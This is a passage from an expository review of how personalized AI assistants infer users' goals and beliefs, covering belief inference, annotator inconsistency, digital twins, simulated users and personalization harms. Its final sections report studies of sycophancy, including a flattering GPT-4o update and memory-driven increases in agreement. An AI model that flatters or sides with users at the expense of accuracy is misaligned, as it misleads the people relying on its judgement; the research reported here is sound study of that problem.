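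T predicts the next situation, s′, and V is the value of being in it. Goal inference normally assumes that T matches how the real world works and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with a known R and solve for T, which describes how the person believes the controls work. They can then use this T to infer what the person wants in a new task.

One known task is not enough to identify a user's beliefs. If the task is to reach a particular square on a grid, the belief that every button leads straight to that square would explain any sequence of buttons. Absurd beliefs like this can be ruled out by requiring beliefs to fit several tasks with different targets. In simulations where the user had the buttons mixed up, the estimate of the user's beliefs improved as the number of known tasks grew. A method that had to infer goals and beliefs together beat chance but did much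 worse than the method that was given known tasks.

For the study with people, Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags' position, one of nine, sets the player's goal. Twelve people practised briefly, then made 45 attempts alone and 45 with an assistant, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers looked for a version of the game's physics under which the unassisted play would have made sense. The best match ran more slowly than the real game and had weaker forces, which fits the researchers' impression that players kept crashing because they underestimated gravity.

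The assistant used this slower game to work out where a player expected a button to take the craft. It then chose the real action that came closest to that result, without knowing where the flags were. With its help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often, and both differences were very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001). They also switched between thrusters more freely, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be chance, so the main change players noticed was that the craft followed their intentions.

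Some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with beliefs. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player thinks about gravity. The study did not compare the assistant with one that only slowed the craft.

It is also weak evidence about unusual players. Because some people played with the assistant first, Reddy and colleagues trained each person's assistant on the pooled play of earlier participants. They later fitted a model to each person's own unassisted play and confirmed that it matched the pooled model. So the anchors revealed a mistake that everyone shared, which a population-level model can represent. The same check would be useful for a writing assistant, where a mismatch between the pooled and personal models would identify the retyper.

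Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs about the controls stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone with some practice but not for a beginner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. It proves that an observer can infer their preferences in some settings and that no method can guarantee this in others.

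Once an anchor has revealed a bias, the bias can even make goals easier to infer, as Chan and colleagues found with their short-sighted drivers.

### Anchoring vignettes and anchor items

Survey researchers apply the same idea to ratings. In the method of anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, people rate themselves on a scale, then rate short descriptions of invented people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in their ratings of them should come from how they use the scale. In one well-known application, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with their own vignette ratings.

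The two users described earlier rated the same three replies 5, 5, 1 and 4, 4, 3. Vignettes could help show how much the second user disliked the third reply. Suppose both users also rate a described exchange in which an assistant confidently gives a wrong answer, and the first user gives it 1. If the second user gives it 3, their 3 probably expresses as much dislike as the first user's 1. If the second user also gives it 1, they thought the third reply was only slightly worse than the other two.

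The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale for the vignettes as they do for their own case. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of whatever the researcher is measuring. Critics doubt both. People may judge themselves more leniently than strangers, or expect more from an assistant handling their own work than from one in a story. A vignette about an invented reference may seem to describe a trivial fault to a poet and a disastrous one to a lawyer. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, checked the method against objective measures of physical and mental functioning in older people in England. Their main tests rejected both assumptions, though a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. When the assumptions fail, the correction can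 add errors as well as remove them.

Test designers use anchor items, which are questions they trust to work alike in every group. Suppose they suspect that the word problems in a mathematics exam are harder for second-language speakers than for equally able first-language speakers. They can match candidates on plain arithmetic questions, rather than on a total score that includes the suspect questions, and then compare their answers to the word problems. But as in the poker example, the designers need an assumption from outside the data to decide which questions to trust, because they cannot detect a difference that affects every question alike from the answers alone.

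### What could serve as an anchor for a chat assistant

Some chat situations come close to a task with a known goal, such as landing between two flags. A user who asks for a paragraph of under 100 words has stated part of the goal, and the assistant can observe how they respond when it delivers one. A programmer usually wants code that passes the tests. A new user could also spend a few minutes on a set exercise, or rate replies described in short vignettes.

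A few anchors can replace a lot of ordinary data. When one user in twenty was a retyper, an assistant needed about 106 ordinary suggestions to reach even odds on whether a retyper was satisfied. If a user instead marks ten suggestions as good and then deletes seven of them, the odds that this user is a retyper are about 20,000 to 1. The anchors help because the assistant then has to tell the retyper's deletion rate of 0.7 from the rate of about 0.07 for other satisfied users, rather than from the dissatisfied users' 0.8.

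That calculation assumes the marks are sincere, but a polite user may mark everything as good. Passing a test is also only part of what a programmer wants, so one who deletes working code may dislike its style. People may edit a practice paragraph less carefully than a letter to a client, and using exercises assumes that habits carry over between similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. Anchors from a user's own work are probably the safest, but they are also the hardest to verify.

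### Ratings without a preference behind them

Using an anchor to learn how a person expresses a goal or a view assumes that they have one. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption for the ratings used to train chat assistants. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people give nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds and illustrate these with cases from PRISM in which the same person scored an identical reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

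| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the person answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47, 1 | 4 |
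| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63, 85 | 1 |

They recommend that designers discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the rating task where it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

The table covers only 44 cases, all chosen because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it can't show how common each kind is among ratings in general, or that one preference in 44 is genuine. The classification also rests on judgement. One question the researchers asked was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. Largely because of this way of sorting cases, they classed all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes.

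The wider counts cover pairs of similar items rated by the same person. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). The figure is 54.9% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of pairs. Neither figure cleanly measures unstable preferences, because a person may have good reason to score two different answers to one question differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply.

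The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. There, 240 of 673 observations (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points. But they came from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request was worse than the other. The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent are better evidence. In these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

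The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators were also more lenient, rating requests as 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, which simulates votes by five annotators, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

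This result needs caution because it uses a different measure of inconsistency, the variation in a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to random sets of that person's scores. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones can look less consistent than someone who rates them all close to 100. A filter based on this measure might therefore remove the more discerning annotator.

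Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators, so a designer could not select consistent annotators by recruiting from particular groups.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues answer six objections. The most serious is that existing methods could handle these problems if designers gave the Bradley-Terry model extra parameters for each annotator and item. They agree that such models exist, but reply that an uninformative response needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. They add that ordinary noise models work poorly when errors are biased towards leniency. The first point is convincing, but the second depends on the doubtful measure of consistency.

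A related objection is that current training works well enough because errors average out over many ratings. Random errors do average out, but a wording that lowers most people's ratings will also lower the average. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting annotators in this way produces a better reward model, so the practical part of the objection remains unanswered.

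They argue that inattention doesn't explain the whole pattern, because people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, and simple carelessness would not explain why inconsistency varies with wording and content. They also argue that repeating a small share of items is affordable, though they don't know how small a share would be enough.

The remaining objections are that human ratings may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, and that the problem may be rare outside these two datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues treat both as open questions, but note that human judgements are still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

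### A steady misreading of "helpful"

Repeating items can expose a person who answers at random, but not one who consistently answers a different question. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third that the user can act on the advice. Each may give the same reply the same score every time. These annotators resemble the retyper, whose behaviour is also perfectly regular but does not mean what the designer assumes.

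As with goals and habits, the remedy depends on why users differ. Personalization suits users who want different things, but if they only read the rating question differently, the question should be reworded, and personalizing would do harm. Suppose two people who have lost their jobs both want practical advice and some sympathy, but one rates replies on information and the other on warmth. An assistant personalized to those ratings would give the first only a list of benefits to claim and the second only condolences.

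A cheap check is not enough to detect differences in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Their procedure for finding differences in interpretation adds at least 50% to the cost, because it includes tests for differential item functioning (DIF) and interviews with 10 to 20 annotators.

A designer could start more simply by replacing "helpful" with narrower questions about whether a reply was informative and whether it was supportive. If the two people agree on both, they were seeing the same qualities in the reply. The designer can then ask which quality each person would want more of, and a difference in those answers is much better evidence of different goals.

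## Does accuracy on a population carry over to the individual?

An assistant can use anchors to learn what one person's behaviour means, but most assistants have few of them and rely on patterns learned from many people. Such a pattern can be accurate for a group even if it is wrong for every member.

### Patterns across people and within one person

In a group of people, the fastest typists tend to make the fewest mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. Yet each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Applying the group's pattern to individuals would wrongly suggest that typists could make fewer mistakes by speeding up. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses this example, from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker, to illustrate Simpson's paradox. The paradox occurs when a trend that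 holds within subgroups or individuals weakens or reverses in the combined data.

The same reversal could mislead a writing assistant. Suppose it has records of two users, each in a good week and a bad week.

| | Edits per page | Satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Light editor, good week | 2 | 5 |
| Light editor, bad week | 4 | 4 |
| Heavy editor, good week | 10 | 8 |
| Heavy editor, bad week | 12 | 7 |

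The heavy editor averages eight more edits than the light editor and three more points of satisfaction, perhaps because people who care about their writing benefit more from the assistant. Each extra edit therefore goes with 0.375 points more satisfaction across users, but half a point less within either user. When the heavy editor moves from 10 edits to 12, an assistant that has learned only from differences between users will estimate that satisfaction rose by 0.75 points, when it actually fell by 1.

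Ergodicity is the condition under which patterns across people also hold within one person over time. It requires homogeneity (the same statistical rule describes everybody) and stationarity (the rule stays the same over time). *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates this with smoking. If 20% of a population smokes, ergodicity would mean that every person is a smoker for 20% of their life. Users' habits with an assistant are unlikely to meet either requirement. Some users may retype suggestions they have deleted while others don't, which breaks homogeneity. A user may also start deleting more after discovering that deletion brings up alternatives, which breaks stationarity.

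Fisher and colleagues used six existing datasets to measure how far real data depart from ergodicity. Five contained repeated mood reports from 78 people with and without anxiety or depression, 83 people with personality disorders, patients in two treatment trials, and 535 members of the Dutch public. The sixth contained heart measurements from 69 people, most of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder or panic disorder. One person's measurements over time show how that person varies, while everyone's first measurement, or everyone's second, shows how people differ at one moment.

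The averages for groups and individuals agreed to some degree, but the variance around the expected value was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. A group statistic can therefore look much more precise than it is for any one member.

Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, highlights a result in which fear always went with avoidance across people, but the link varied much more within individuals. Some people showed no link, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. Some of these reversals may be chance, because answers one person gives a few hours apart resemble each other and so carry less information than answers from separate people, which makes individual correlations noisy. Even so, an assistant would have no good grounds for treating avoidance as a sign of fear in every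 user.

Lundh also describes a study that followed individuals as they repeatedly filled in a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire measures five traits across people, but each individual's answers varied along two, three or four dimensions, depending on the person, and the questions grouped together differently. Tests of measurement invariance between groups would not detect this difference.

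*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used data from more than 4,000 young people who pressed a button when an arrow appeared, unless a signal told them to stop. It related brain activity to reaction time both by comparing people's averages and by following each person from trial to trial. The two sets of results differed widely and in some places had opposite signs. The links between brain and behaviour also differed between people who adjusted their self-control well during the task and those who adjusted it badly. However, the two analyses used somewhat different measures of brain activity, and the maps across people included correlations as low as 0.05, so part of the disagreement may have other causes.

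### What group data can still predict

Results like these have led some psychologists to the drastic conclusion that differences between people reveal nothing about changes within any one person. *Statistics is not measurement* argues for this on the grounds that people vary, change and develop.

In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried argue that this goes too far. They describe a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes. A group-level pattern may hold within individuals once a researcher accounts for how people differ or change, a situation Adolf and Fried call conditional equivalence.

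The two editors both lose half a point of satisfaction with each extra edit, so an assistant that compares users only with their own usual amount of editing can learn this slope from one and apply it to the other. The assistant combines a slope from population data with a baseline from the user's own record. The method fails if the slope differs between people, as it does for people who approach what they fear. Adolf and Fried accept that the number of differences a researcher must account for, and whether the remaining conclusion is still meaningful, depend on the case.

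Suppose a designer runs an experiment that gives a new version of an assistant to a random half of users. Comparing the two halves shows the version's average effect, however much people differ, but not which users it helped and which it harmed.

Group data can be the best available guide to a stranger even when ergodicity fails completely. If 20% of people smoke, 20% is the right probability that a randomly chosen stranger smokes, although hardly anyone is a smoker for exactly a fifth of their life. The figure becomes a bad guide only if the forecaster keeps using it after seeing the stranger light a cigarette. Population-level deletion rates are likewise a reasonable starting point for a new user, but a retyper's log contains no evidence as clear as seeing someone light a cigarette.

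### Digital twins and the people they imitate

A digital twin is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Businesses and social scientists want to use twins in place of survey respondents. Researchers can also use twins to test how much a long personal profile helps a model predict what someone will do in a new situation, as a personalized assistant must.

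Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The new studies asked about such things as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news, and produced 164 outcomes to compare. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and then answered the new questions in that person's place. The researchers scored each answer as

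accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

| What the twin was based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
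|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the score for random answers, 0.629. On a seven-point scale, it means that predictions miss by a point and a half on average. Adding all the personal information reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point on that scale. The difference in accuracy between predictions based on 14 demographic facts and those based on 500 answers could easily be due to chance.

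The correlation improved more than the accuracy did, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. For example, two people with similar backgrounds might rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on the full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair is in the right order. An assistant with a full profile could therefore be fairly good at telling which of two users is more dissatisfied but still misjudge how dissatisfied each of them is.

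The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins with full profiles were closer on average to twins with only demographic facts than to the people they were meant to imitate, differing by 0.132 and 0.252 respectively on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

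Some errors ran in the same direction for many people. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts, and tended to show perfect knowledge on questions that people often got wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a language model as the human model for a chat assistant, but this approach would have to overcome errors of this kind. An assistant that assumes users know everything the language model knows may mistake an uninformed choice for a preference.

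Earlier results for digital twins were more encouraging, partly because researchers measured something different. Peng and colleagues note that a 2024 study, which built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people, reported much higher correlations. That study calculated correlations across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A twin that always gave the average person's answer would do well when scored across questions, because people agree about many things, but would score zero across people.

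The weak results might be due to the language model, or the 500 answers might contain little information relevant to the new questions. To find out which, Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to train a separate model for each of 106 outcomes. XGBoost had an advantage over the twins because it learned from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation that XGBoost reached with about 180 participants and the accuracy it reached with about 75.

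The language model was therefore useful, because it had no answers to the new questions. But much of what made people's answers differ was apparently missing from their profiles, or too weak for either method to detect. Although XGBoost had hundreds of answers per person, it had at most 650 people to learn from, so a larger sample might reveal more.

A writing assistant can predict a user's future deletions from past ones, which should work better than predicting someone's view of hiring algorithms from a personality test. This advantage shrinks when the user starts a different kind of document or when the assistant has to infer why the user is deleting text.

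Newer models didn't help much in this study. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the participants' earlier answers. The ordinary GPT-4.1, with its randomness setting at zero, had the best overall results, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

### People at the ends of the scale

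*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) examined whether digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as specific people, do worse for people who are far from average. The models were given the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked to complete a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person would. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5. For Openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, GPT-4's scores were off by 0.50 on average when it answered one question at a time. Scores drawn at random from a large reference population were off by 0.68. GPT-4's average error looks good, but the results look less good when they are split by people's real scores.

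| People, by their real Openness score | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |
| Everyone | 0.50 |

GPT-4 did worse than the random draws for the least open people, probably because it described nearly everyone as open. Half the people in the sample scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that does this will be right about most of them.

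The models achieved much of their accuracy without the posts. GPT-4's error on Openness was 0.58 without any posts, only slightly worse than with them. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had an error of 0.47 without posts. Longer extracts from the posts did not consistently reduce the error.

Some results were better. GPT-4 made some use of the posts in more than one part of the Agreeableness range, and when the researchers told it a person's five scores, it could often answer the questionnaire to match. But the lowest quarter contains only about 31 people. All four models (the fourth was Mistral 7B) are also old or small by 2026 standards, so the size of these errors may not apply to current models.

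When the evidence about a person is weak, guessing close to the average is the best way to keep errors small overall. To minimize squared error, a forecaster whose evidence correlates at r with people's real answers should make predictions whose standard deviation is r times that of the answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the predictions should vary a fifth as much as the answers.

This policy is hard on unusual people. Suppose answers on a seven-point scale average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one person's true answer is 7, two standard deviations above the average. If answers and evidence follow the usual bell curve, the forecaster's average prediction for such people is

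4 + 0.2² × (7 − 4) = 4.12

The correlation affects the prediction twice, because weak evidence usually makes an extreme person look only slightly unusual and the forecaster then rightly discounts that evidence. Raising the correlation to 0.5 would move the prediction only to 4.75. The forecaster's reasoning is sound, and no other policy based on the same evidence would do better on average. The policy keeps errors small for the many people near the middle by allowing large errors for a few.

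The lack of variation that Peng and colleagues found is therefore a clear defect in twins meant to represent a population, but less clearly one in twins meant to predict individuals. An assistant trained to minimize its average error will also tend to make predictions that vary less than people do, however large its model. Better evidence about the user would help, and so would asking them a question.

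### Matching an average without tracking individuals

A simulated population can also reproduce an experiment's results while containing no information about who gave which answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed 12 experiments on the people who had answered the 500 questions, using existing twins based on GPT-4.1-mini. Each experiment compared two versions of a problem. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, changing the version shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so by the usual standard the twins replicated the experiment.

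Wang and colleagues then checked whether, among people who had seen the same version, those who gave unusually high answers had twins that did the same. The correlation was 0.003, and the median across the experiments was 0.028. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong, so accuracy about the average effect did not guarantee accuracy about individuals, or vice versa.

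Randomly reassigning simulated answers among people would leave the average result unchanged, so an accurate average doesn't show that the answers match the right individuals. The designer of a personalized assistant could run a similar test by randomly swapping profiles among users. If the assistant's predictions are just as accurate afterwards, the profiles weren't helping it predict individual behaviour.

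Few of the 12 experiments were obviously related to the information in people's profiles, which could explain the low correlations. Wang and colleagues therefore added a case about how supporters of each American party think the other party sees them, where knowing someone's party should help. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B. Newer models and richer profiles improved some results, but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to survey.

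Twins show the same pattern when they act rather than answer questions. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people in a network played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them for a higher payoff. The researchers did not give the models profiles of particular players, so they could compare only overall patterns. Of nine open-weight models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average and reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off.

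The simulated players were too alike, however. On a regular grid network, the share of rounds in which a player cooperated had a standard deviation of 0.170 among people and 0.069 among the language model's players. Making a fifth of the simulated players choose at random improved the match in some ways, but, as with retypers, the added noise did not reproduce people's habits, and the simulated players still responded to their neighbours' choices differently from people.

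Separate models for narrower groups may do better. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a system that represents merchants who take card payments in person. It has 400 small models, each trained on text from a cluster of merchants who write alike. The median cluster scored 0.775 on the accuracy formula that Peng and colleagues used. This score isn't directly comparable with their 0.748, because the questions were different and some questions are much easier to guess than others. It also doesn't show whether the system can tell apart two merchants in the same cluster.

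### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers often test assistants with simulated users, which are language models playing the user. Much of the evidence on when assistants should ask questions comes from such tests. They are cheap and fast, but their results carry over to real users only if the simulated users behave like real ones.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers of an online shop, using 18 tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. Each person followed written instructions for four tasks, such as returning an item or changing an order, while chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o. A task succeeded only if the agent left the shop's records exactly right and gave the customer all the information the instructions asked for.

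The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With real customers who were White speakers of Standard American English, the average was almost the same, at 50.6%. But when compared at each level of difficulty, the two rates differed by 11.7 percentage points on average.

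The errors cancelled out because they ran in both directions. Among all the American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of real customers. The small number of trial runs explains part of the first discrepancy. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about one chance in three of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks it never completed in simulation were probably not that hard.

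The agent did considerably worse with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with White speakers of Standard American English (SAE). In the table, "mismatch" is the average difference between real and simulated customers across the levels of difficulty.

| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAVE | Mismatch, SAE | Mismatch, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
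| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The difference in success between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points. But that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers, compared with about 40 people in each of the other dialect groups. If every conversation is treated as independent, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 31 points.

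Similar caution applies to the mismatch figures. With 40 people in a group, even a perfect simulated customer would show a mismatch of about 5 points by chance. Differences of two or three points between age groups therefore mean little, but the overall difference between 11.7 and 20.3 is harder to attribute to chance. A developer who relied on simulated customers would get a roughly correct average for one group and an estimate more than ten points too high for the other.

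Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, and none of the differences between countries was statistically significant. With groups of this size, a real difference of several points could easily go undetected. The simulated customers were as poor a guide to the Indian participants as to young AAVE speakers, with a mismatch of 18.9 for both.

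With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange. This happened in 39.0% of their tasks, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers and 32.2% for simulated customers. This would fit with the agent having more trouble understanding AAVE speakers, but the study can't confirm that explanation. The researchers selected participants by race and self-reported dialect together, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

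The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones to judge who caused each failure. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with real customers to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Real people were ambiguous, misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. A developer who tests only with simulated customers will tend to improve how the agent carries out clear requests, and will see fewer of the unclear requests that real people make.

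The study is indirect evidence about goal inference. Participants acted on goals someone else had written and told the agent what those goals were, so it did not have to infer them from habits such as deleting or retyping. The results show that an agent's success can differ greatly between groups even when users state their goals.

These results also concern a single agent, based on a model released in May 2024, so the gaps may be larger or smaller with current agents. Seshadri and colleagues did vary the model that played the customer. Across the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with the newer Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have communicated more clearly, or its training data may have included the benchmark. Either way, the higher score doesn't show that it behaves more like a real customer.

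Some differences between real and simulated customers are easy to detect. The simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as real people, and asked about twice as many questions. Telling them to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some of the groups they had represented worst. But a developer can choose a correction like that only after seeing how real members of those groups behave.

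## What personalization costs

More information about a user can help an assistant correct the errors of a population-level model, but it also gives the assistant more ways to do harm. Some of these harms come from using a profile badly, and better engineering should reduce them, but others get worse as the profile becomes more accurate.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple way most chat assistants personalize. The assistant saves short statements about the user, such as "the user is vegetarian", and software inserts them before the user's first message in later conversations. Much of the evidence on harm therefore concerns personal facts that the model reads before it answers, rather than numerical estimates of a user's habits.

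### Agreement that grows with context

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Training on users' reactions encourages it, because people may give a pleasing reply a thumbs-up even if it is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also reports that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

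Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for such an effect. Over two weeks, 38 American college students each put about 90 everyday questions to a chatbot. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context, and how many percentage points a student's past conversations or a memory profile distilled from them added.

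| Model | No context | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Knowledge of the student may not have caused these large increases. Unrelated conversations with no personal information also added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which could account for part of their effect. In the two models the researchers checked, how accurately the model had guessed a student's personality made no significant difference. The models may treat personal context as a cue to be agreeable. The Llama result is also less reliable than the others because the researchers had to discard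 the 38% of student histories that made the model produce gibberish.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the plain chat history. Extracting memories from the chats added substantially to the sycophancy, possibly because the resulting summary keeps a user's opinion but drops the hesitations and corrections around it.

Political explanations gave a different result. Jain and colleagues had two models explain ten policy topics with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The history made no significant difference on average, but the better a model had guessed a student's politics, the more its explanations leaned toward them. Explanations from a model that understood the student's politics very accurately scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point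 scale than those from a model with no understanding of them. This form of sycophancy grows as the user model improves, though a mild lean toward a reader's views may also help them follow an explanation.

An assistant can adapt its tone to a user without adapting its judgement. Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured the two separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. When they gave nine models invented descriptions of users, the models generally became more sympathetic and more hesitant. But when giving personal advice, the models challenged the user's view of the problem more often, using the user's traits to suggest another way of seeing it. In debates, they became more open to the user's position, and the one model tested over ten rounds abandoned its own position more often when the rebuttals drew on personal experience.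 On factual questions, the descriptions had no systematic effect.

Kelley and Riedl used stories from the same Reddit forum and found that personal information did not make the models more likely to excuse the storyteller. Their result may differ from the table above because they gave the models randomly generated traits and no instruction to use them. Together, the two studies suggest that an assistant can have a lot of information about someone without excusing them, and that the format of the information and the instructions around it strongly affect the result.

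Users are unlikely to push assistants towards independent views. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in Britain each discussed a topic, such as taxing the rich, with an assistant that took a fixed side. They rated the assistant more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of that change may be regression to the mean, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The ratings matter more here, because an assistant trained to raise them would learn to take each user's side.

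### Memories in the wrong place

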